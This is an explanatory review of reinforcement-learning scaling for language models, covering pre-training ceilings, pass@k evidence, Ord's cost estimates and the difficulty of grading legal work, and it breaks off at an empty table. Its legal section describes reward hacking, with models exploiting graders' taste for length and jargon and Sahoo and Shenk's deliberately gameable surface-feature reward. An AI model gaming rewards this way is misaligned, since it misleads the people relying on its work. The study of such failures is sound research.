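Shen, Li and colleagues tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), where they could control everything the models had seen. They pre-trained small models on the moves of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pre-training and RL with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

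Pre-training loss predicted the results of RL very well. Among models given the same amount of RL compute, those with a lower loss nearly always had a higher pass rate, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Shen and colleagues had to rely on ten models to estimate the ceilings themselves. Each model had 20 million parameters, but they differed in how much pre-training they had received. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a linear function of pre-training loss accounted for 90% of the variation.

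The result supports the idea that RL ceilings rise with better pre-training, but it comes from chess models 400 times smaller than the model in Khatri's main experiments. The researchers couldn't estimate ceilings for the larger chess models because those models never came close enough to levelling off. Getting them there would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run. The researchers also pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and applied RL to versions trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pre-training again did better and improved faster, but this test compared results at given amounts of RL compute, not ceilings.

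However, extra compute was sometimes better used on RL than on more pre-training. For the models with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the starting model was weak, extra RL couldn't make up for too little pre-training, but once the model was good enough, RL improved it more than pre-training did for the same compute.

Training between pre-training and RL can also raise the ceiling. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of S-curve to study a model with 7 billion parameters. With RL alone, its average score on mathematics tests had an estimated ceiling of 74.3. After learning to imitate up to 889,000 worked solutions, the model reached 76.9 before any RL, and RL then raised the score further. The solutions came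 from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This is a good way for a small model to catch up, but a developer whose model is already the best has no stronger model to imitate.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL may depend on pre-training because it mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has. The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL. Each model got many attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

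If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | Any of 16 attempts | Any of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, while the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

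Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 821 competition-level mathematics problems that they kept out of training.

| RL training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved in any of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
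| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate on single attempts almost tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five percentage points. The pattern was the same in programming and in problems with images. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers conclude that current RL makes a model choose good lines of reasoning more often but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

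Lucky guesses could explain part of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of simpler word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions for 5 of 6. The programming results also suggest that the base model's success isn't just luck, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

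Even if RL adds only reliability, that can be very useful, because someone without an answer key usually can't tell which of 256 attempts is correct. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 12% of such tasks, while one that does so 99% of the time will complete 82%. RL could therefore lengthen time horizons considerably without teaching the model any step it couldn't already do.

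Even if this view is right, the gains may be far from exhausted. After 450 steps of RL, the model in the table solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% in 256 attempts. All six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried left a gap of more than 40 points between these two scores. They say current methods are far from making full use of the base model.

### Longer training and outside help

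Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and wrote that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many turns might give different results. The main attempt to test longer training is ProRL, a method other researchers published a month later. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL's developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The developers took special measures to keep training stable and reported that the model found solutions beyond its original abilities.

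*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL's model with its base model and finds evidence for both sides. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. On the ordinary version, the base model succeeded 14% of the time with one attempt and always within 64. ProRL's model succeeded on its first attempt every time, so RL had made an existing ability reliable. On a version with 20 points, the base model's success rate was zero with either one or two attempts, while ProRL's model succeeded 88% of the time on its first attempt. On some other tasks, ProRL's model could solve a narrower range of problems than the base model.

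The length of training probably explains some of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of RL but solved afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. But the paper finds that longer RL can modestly improve reasoning if the model still has room to improve.

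The dispute is also about definitions, as the chess experiments show. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also reinforced wrong moves, but it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues call this "tail discovery". By Yue's measure, it might not count as discovery, because a model that chooses a move 4% of the time is almost certain to choose it at least once in 256 attempts.

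But a solution often requires several such moves. If a puzzle takes three in a row and the model has a 4% chance of finding each, it will solve the puzzle about once in 16,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 2%. If RL on shorter puzzles raises the chance of finding each move to 50%, the model will solve the long puzzle one time in eight. Before that training, it could find each move but almost never the complete solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure, which is that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A claim that RL adds no new abilities therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

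Outside help can extend a model's range more directly. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began with problems that teach a model nothing because every attempt fails. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. They then chose 20 of these, had a teacher model write worked solutions, trained the original model to imitate them, and continued with ordinary RL. They repeated this process three times.

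Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which agrees with Yue's result. With the worked solutions, the share rose by 9.8 points. So a little guidance can let RL make progress on problems where it was stuck, at least in mathematics. Cai and colleagues relied on a teacher that could already explain these problems. For the strongest models, that help would have to come from human experts or from a way of breaking hard problems into parts the model can already solve.

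## How much does further reinforcement learning cost?

A better starting model or training recipe can raise the performance ceiling of an RL run, but the developer also has to pay for the extra training. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that more RL will soon become prohibitively expensive. He thinks RL improved models cheaply in 2024 and 2025 only because developers had started with so little of it. He also posted the argument as a preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed.

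### Ord's estimate

When OpenAI announced o1, it published one chart of the model's AIME score against RL compute and another against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, which are logarithmic, but Ord judges that each covers a hundredfold increase. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute.

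The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, but about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord checked this against a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

He also compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3's results. That fits the estimate, since half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

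Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation, which is a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Earlier research suggests that getting the same gain from inference takes about 1,000 times the compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, it would take six, or a million times the RL compute.

### Why the first increases were cheap

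Total training compute is the sum of pre-training and RL. If pre-training counts as 1, the total changes as follows:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Total relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that each row adds roughly 16 points on a test like the AIME. The first step raises total training compute by 9%, while the step after RL has caught up with pre-training multiplies it by 5.5. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose RL used compute equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute, falls between the first two rows. xAI seems to have reached the third row by July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 with a chart showing similar amounts of compute for both stages. Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

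Ord estimates that developers had by then increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about 500,000. To illustrate the scale, he imagines replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. He expected that one more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring another jump in reasoning, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

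The same arithmetic is behind the forecast that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. Suppose a developer's total compute triples every year, and the share used for RL rises from 1% to 50% over two years. RL compute then grows about 21-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, RL compute can only triple each year. If gains from RL grow with the logarithm of compute, the yearly gain falls by nearly two-thirds. In that forecast, the doubling time for time horizons lengthens from about three and a half months back to seven.

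### How much a model learns from one attempt

Ord had suggested a reason for RL's poor returns two weeks earlier, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures what a model can learn in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, the model receives the correct token at every position. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Later in training, the model can already predict most of the text, so each token provides only about 3 bits of new information.

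In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in that result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt passed or failed gives the model at most 1 bit of information when its chance of success is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt by a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1 can take more than 10,000 tokens, so the model receives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. Pre-training would then provide roughly a million times as much information for the same compute, and the gap would widen as tasks got longer.

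Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information available. Partial credit could supply more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also much more useful than others. For example, learning whether a program works is far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits the range of things RL teaches.

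A further reply is that inefficient training may not matter much. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes optimists who accept that models need about a million times as much experience as people do, but see this as a one-time cost spread over billions of user sessions. That works as long as someone can afford the one-time cost, which Ord doubts.

The most damaging objection is that a constant inefficiency can't explain a flatter line. A reader whom Ord addresses as Jacob made this point in the comments on the forum version of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale?* If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same learning, the whole curve would move right on a logarithmic chart, but each further tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. The slope changes only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues.

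Longer attempts could halve the slope. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute therefore grew with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allowed only 10 times as many steps. Ord agreed that his information argument doesn't account for the whole effect.

Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pre-training, while Ord's estimate implies three times as many. A GPT generation would therefore take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute on Jacob's figures, compared with a million times on Ord's. If RL and pre-training compute start out equal, even Jacob's figures would multiply the total training cost by 500 to 5,000.

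### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the data behind the 10,000-fold figure is limited. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and outsiders don't know the details that often change such trends. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that a straight line on this kind of chart is usually the middle of an S-curve, and that a model can produce a similar line just by making more attempts.

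The 100% limit on the score is a smaller problem. It could distort a comparison between lines that start at different heights, but repeating the calculation with odds gives a similar result. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, and going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4. Since 16 is 4 × 4, RL still needs twice as many tenfold increases. Using points or odds on either of OpenAI's RL charts gives a figure between about 4,000 and 11,000 for the rise from 20% to 80%.

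The millionfold figure is much less secure, because a small error in the slope has a large effect over so many tenfold increases. If RL needs 1.8 times as many tenfold increases as inference, as the o1 charts suggest when gains are measured in points, the figure falls from a million to about 280,000. It also depends on whether a conversion between training and inference from earlier research applies to reasoning models.

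Ord's estimate also assumes that the training method stays the same. Epoch AI cites experiments in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and Epoch AI thinks better methods and training tasks have probably improved the returns since then. If the slope doubled, scaling RL would improve performance as much as scaling inference does, and a gain equal to one GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much RL compute. A developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training would still need 500 times its total training compute. Better methods could therefore make the next few increases in RL compute worthwhile without making a full GPT generation's gain from RL alone affordable.

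Comparing RL with inference also leaves out tasks where more inference doesn't help. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that GPT-4 with a huge amount of inference compute would level off well below GPT-5 with the same amount, and that RL is meant to raise this limit. Epoch AI agrees that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. The gains on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute. Ord replies that RL delivers much of this benefit by enabling longer reasoning, so users still have to pay for the extra tokens.

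### Paying for longer reasoning

Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between the two models at that length is the direct gain from RL, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

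| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares show when users have to pay for a gain, but they don't show that RL contributed little. RL taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, so the gains in the third column needed both the RL and the longer answers. The results also come from only one pair of models, at the very start of reasoning training.

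A company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord doubts that customers will accept large increases in the cost of inference. A subscriber at $20 a month pays a little under $1 a day, so 1,000 times the inference per question would cost nearly $1,000 a day at constant prices. He thinks most people would pay $10 a day at most, though some businesses might pay much more. The commenter who raised the limits of inference replied that a model capable of longer tasks is also worth more.

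In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a 2025 METR chart to compare the costs of AI models with human wages. He divided the cost of running a model on a task by the hours the task takes a person. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical task length, models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do, at about $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. The o3 figure is for tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which o3 failed half the time. Ord warns that METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices, so the true costs may be several times lower.

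Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to part of this reasoning in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so a rising cost per task is not a problem if it stays the same fraction of the human cost. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. Ord's hourly figures, which already account for task length, offer the objection some support. GPT-5 cost about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while the older o3 cost $350 an hour on shorter ones.

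The price of a given level of ability also falls after a model first reaches it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell roughly threefold. That is a little over fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. The savings come from cheaper hardware, more concise reasoning, and smaller models that learn from larger ones. Epoch AI cautions that these small models tend to be brittle and to do better on tests than in real use.

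If an improvement the size of a GPT generation had to come from inference alone, it would take 1,000 times the inference compute, and at this rate of savings the price would need three to four years to fall back to where it started. Cheap access to each new ability would therefore still arrive, but years after the ability itself.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Progress did not slow in the year after Ord's essay, and the hardest FrontierMath problems went from mostly unsolved to nearly all solved. But this isn't a clean test of Ord's argument, because he estimated what RL can achieve by itself, and OpenAI credits Astra to both pre-training and RL.

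New figures suggest that pre-training contributed a good deal. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the losses of the company's base models on a fixed set of held-out data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. This means that the typical probability the models give to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, and then to more than 45%.

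*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This would mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, which agrees with Ord's account of those years. The later fall is evidence against his suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, which he had already conceded was stronger than he intended. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect the comparison, and it admits that its held-out dataset is small.

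OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The figures can't show how much models gained from longer reasoning, because reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that OpenAI lists this among the measure's limits.

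There appears to be no public breakdown of the gains between GPT-5 and Astra. Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that some of the improvement doesn't depend on longer answers. But in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) says longer reasoning is probably responsible for the recent speed-up in general capabilities. He adds that some models now keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever used in training. If that becomes common, developers could train on shorter attempts, which give more information for the same compute, and leave the longest reasoning to customers who will pay for it.

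The forecasts of slower growth have not come true so far. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that large increases in RL had not produced very large jumps, and expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. From GPT-5's 3 hours, that rate implies a little over 6 hours by February 2026. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, although its confidence interval includes 6 hours. METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress up to October 2026, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

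The expected slowdown may still come in 2027. RL seems to be taking a growing share of developers' effort. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at the data company Scale AI who said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers one supplier's projects and doesn't measure any developer's use of compute. Larger pre-training runs also delay the point at which RL makes up most of the cost of training. If a developer that spends equally on RL and pre-training makes pre-training ten times as large, RL falls to a tenth of pre-training, and the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 1.8 instead of 5.5. The developer can then afford that increase more easily, but only after paying for the larger pre-training run.

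## Why is law harder to train on than mathematics?

Estimates of the cost of reinforcement learning usually count the computing and treat grading as nearly free. That is reasonable when a program checks the answers. Programs can rarely check legal work, and the alternative is paying lawyers to grade it.

### What a grader has to judge

Suppose an employee's contract bars her from working for a competitor for two years after she leaves, and a model writes a memo on whether the clause is enforceable. The grader has to decide whether the memo raises the right issues, relies on statutes and cases that are real and current, applies them soundly to her situation, and gives advice she can use.

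| Part of the memo | What a program can check | What needs a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Whether each item on a prepared list appears | Whether the list is complete, and which issues matter most |
| Authorities | Whether a cited case exists and a quotation matches its text | Whether the case supports the point and still carries weight |
| Application to the facts | Dates, sums, and whether every stage of a legal test appears | Whether two years is reasonable for this job |
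| Advice | Length, format and the presence of a conclusion | Whether the client could safely act on it |

The lawyer's judgements can be very detailed. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional reasoning, 182 experts wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 marking criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response earns at least 8 points for meeting an essential criterion, and can lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, for example. The legal criteria fall into eight categories, including legal accuracy, correct procedure, application of the law to the facts, handling of uncertainty and practical usefulness.

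A maths problem usually has one correct answer, but two good lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about the same clause. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a survey of research on grading legal answers, that German examiners must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. This makes even adding up the points difficult. In Nagl's example, a first question is worth four points and a second is worth six, but the second arises only if the first gets a particular answer. In the memo, the first question might be whether the employee made a valid contract. If the memo defensibly concludes that she didn't, it never has to address whether the clause is reasonable. Scoring that memo out of ten marks down a sound answer, while scoring it out of four gives full marks for much less work. With RL, the second scoring method could teach a model to end every memo at the first question.

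### The cost of human grading

A training run of 1,000 steps with 768 rollouts per step, the batch size in Khatri's standard setup, produces 768,000 answers. If a lawyer takes 20 minutes to grade each one, the grading takes 256,000 hours, or 128 working years of 2,000 hours. At $100 an hour, it costs $25.6 million.

Unit tests cost far less. Even if testing each answer took ten minutes of processor time, at an assumed 5 cents an hour, the total would be $6,400, or one four-thousandth of the lawyers' bill. In a small legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a program to score about 15,000 answers during training. The whole run, including scoring, took 4.2 hours on one GPU. Lawyers working at the assumed rate would have needed about 5,000 hours to grade the same answers.

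A leading developer could afford $25.6 million, a small part of the reported cost of training GPT-6 Astra. But training can't move to the next step until the grades arrive. With 256 lawyers working at once, each step would take an hour, and the whole run would take 25 weeks of 40 hours. Developers also need many experimental runs, and each produces new answers to grade. Grading the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run this way would have cost about $177 million.

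Writing a marking scheme once for each question saves some of this work. Nagl reports that experts needed about three hours per item for one Chinese legal benchmark, including writing the scheme. But a person or a model judge still has to apply the scheme to every answer.

### How far lawyers agree

Paying for lawyers doesn't guarantee consistent grades. In a 1968 study described by Nagl, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging several graders helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

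R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one grader. For 17 professors the formula gives 0.96, which matches the study. Reaching 0.9 would take seven graders for every answer and would raise the bill for the imagined run to $179 million.

More recent studies also find moderate agreement. The PRBench figure below covers law and finance together, and the others come from Nagl's survey. The studies use different statistics, so the rows are not directly comparable.

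| Answers | Graders | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| German case solutions | Three reviewers, working independently | Reliability of one grader: 0.63 |
| Swiss law exams | Three experts | Weighted kappa: 0.49 |
| US legal research | Attorneys, on yes-or-no criteria | Kappa: 0.64 |
| PRBench tasks | Two experts, on yes-or-no criteria | Kappa: 0.589 |
| Thai bar exam essays | Three examiners | Alpha: 0.36 overall, 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit |

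Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If answers meet about half the criteria, two experts judging at random would agree 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.589 then means the actual experts agree on about 79% of criteria.

Random disagreement of this size would not stop RL from working. Suppose each criterion has a correct verdict, and each expert independently gets it wrong 12% of the time. Two such experts would agree on 79% of verdicts. Their mistakes would shrink the gap in average score between good and bad answers by about a quarter, according to the faulty-checker formula used earlier for mathematics. A lawyer's strictness matters even less if the same lawyer grades all the attempts at a question, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

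Preferences that graders share are more dangerous because the model can exploit them. Studies in Nagl's survey found that human graders give higher marks to longer answers and to answers with more legal jargon. A model can easily add length and jargon without improving its analysis.

Clearer instructions reduce disagreement among graders. When 15 or 16 people graded each script from a German mock exam without a points scheme, the highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another German exam, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. The Thai results suggest that much of the remaining disagreement arises where the rules leave room for it.

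Lawyers may also be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. Nagl describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 when they scored answers against a list of criteria. Real answers may be harder to rank, since one may be better on the law and another on the facts. Pairwise grading also takes more work, because eight answers to a question make 28 pairs.

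### Courts, changing law and confidential files

Grading legal advice against a court's decision instead of a lawyer's opinion also has problems. The employee and her former employer may settle, in which case no court rules on the clause. If they go to trial, the decision may take years and depend on a witness, a procedural mistake or the judge's view of what is fair. The decision would also show only whether the clause was enforceable, not whether a memo written long before had given good advice on the evidence then available.

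Even a court's answer can become wrong. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) discusses a US dispute about whether a dredge counts as a vessel. In 1992, an appeals court decided that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. The court of appeals treated that decision as settling the dredge's status, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that the dredge was a vessel. A model trained on an answer key written between those two decisions would have been rewarded for the wrong conclusion.

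Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the answer to a legal question can change when new legislation passes. In July 2026, the European Union postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that grade exams, to December 2027. An answer about the deadline that was correct in June was wrong a month later. Developers can date their questions and update their answer keys, but someone has to track changes in the law.

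Law also differs from place to place. A clause may be valid in one state and void in the next, so a developer who wants a model to give reliable advice everywhere needs far more answer keys than types of question. The tasks in PRBench cover 114 countries and dependencies, and 47 US states and territories. *LexRubric* (2026), which tests models on open-ended Chinese legal tasks, suggests that a mismatch in law and language contributed to the weak results of two models built mainly for other legal systems.

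Confidentiality makes the material even scarcer. Lawyers generally have to keep their clients' documents secret, so the memos, the facts behind them and what happened afterwards mostly stay in private files. Programmers publish bug reports, code and tests in huge numbers, which let DeepSeek adapt thousands of real repairs for training. The PRBench experts instead wrote new questions inspired by their own work. Invented tasks protect clients but are expensive and may leave out the untidy details that make real cases difficult.

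### Exam questions and past judgments

Some legal questions do have known answers, and researchers have used them for RL. In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, mostly from the Chinese bar exam. They first trained it to imitate worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO on 8,000 questions. Most of the reward depended on whether the model's chosen options exactly matched the answer key. The rest depended on correct formatting and a judge model's rating of the legal reasoning.

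| Version | Average score on three legal tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.6% |
| After imitating worked reasoning | 48.0% |
| After RL | 50.4% |
| With repeated review and revision of its answers | 53.2% |

RL therefore added 2.4 percentage points, and extra inference compute added another 2.8. These are modest gains from a small training run. The developers acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the model's reasoning step by step and that the training data contain only multiple-choice questions. A lawyer asked about the two-year clause has to answer without a list of options.

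Past judgments provide a different kind of answer key. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, trained models to identify the relevant statute, predict the criminal charge and the sentence, find similar cases and calculate sums of money. In each task, a program could compare the model's answer with a known one. Their method also tries to reward useful reasoning:

reward for the answer = correctness × σ(0.2 × gain in confidence)

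The gain is how much more confident the model becomes in its answer after writing out its reasoning, and σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The reward is half the correctness score if the reasoning makes no difference to the model's confidence, and more if the reasoning increases it. A wrong answer that scores zero for correctness still gets no reward.

The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 61.4 to 71.4 on the types of task used in training, but only from 76.6 to 78.5 on other legal tests. Much of the gain on the trained types of task came from RL. In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing the RL stage lowered the average from 73.5 to 67.6, and removing only the confidence term lowered it to 70.5.

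Dai and colleagues introduced that term because checking only the final answer overlooks the quality of the reasoning. But it measures how far an argument persuades the model, and a bad argument can be persuasive. Past judgments also record what courts did, so a model rewarded for predicting the sentences they imposed will learn the courts' habits along with the law, including habits that an appeal court would correct.

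### Writing the law as a program

Heydari and Leowald propose a more ambitious answer key, in which a language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language and a small, separate program would check the result, much as Lean checks a mathematical proof. In RL, a translation would earn full reward if it was well formed and passed a set of tests, partial reward if it was well formed but failed some of them, and none otherwise. Legal experts would write the first translations, and the tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples.

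Deadlines show how well this could work. In German law, a period triggered by an event starts on the following day. If the event happens on 31 January 2026 and the period is one month, it ends on 28 February because there is no 31 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. A program can carry out every step once it has the rules and the public holidays. This is useful because missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims in figures Heydari and Leowald cite from an Oregon lawyers' insurance fund.

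Other legal tests depend on judgement. When US courts consider whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states, they ask, among other things, whether the activity is economic. The checking program could confirm that a memo discusses all five factors in the test, in the right order, without contradicting itself, but it couldn't determine whether the activity is in fact economic. Similarly, it could confirm that the employee's memo discusses whether two years is reasonable, but not that the conclusion is right.

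A translation may also encode the wrong rule. In an earlier experiment, 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were formally valid code, but valid code can still misstate the tax. Heydari and Leowald accept that this gap between valid and correct code will remain. They argue that the reward can't be gamed, because the checker never rewards an output it can't certify. Certification ensures that conclusions follow from the accepted premises, but a model can still earn the reward for a complete, orderly memo that judges every factor poorly.

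They reply that the uncertain part of the law shrinks as courts decide more cases, since each ruling settles the answer for similar facts. But the dredge dispute shows that a higher court can reopen a question that seemed settled. Clients are also more likely to pay for a memo when the answer is uncertain, so even if a large part of the law is checkable, that part may leave out much of what lawyers do. The proposal has no results yet, because such a system hasn't been compared with existing legal AI.

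### Rewarding the look of legal writing

If nobody can check the substance cheaply, a developer might be tempted to reward features that good legal writing tends to have. Sahoo and Shenk chose such a reward to show how it fails. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 16 types of yes-or-no legal question with the reward

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The formula counted each feature as the number of standard deviations it was above or below the untrained model's average, up to a limit of 3. It ignored whether the model gave an answer and whether that answer was correct.

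| Measured on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
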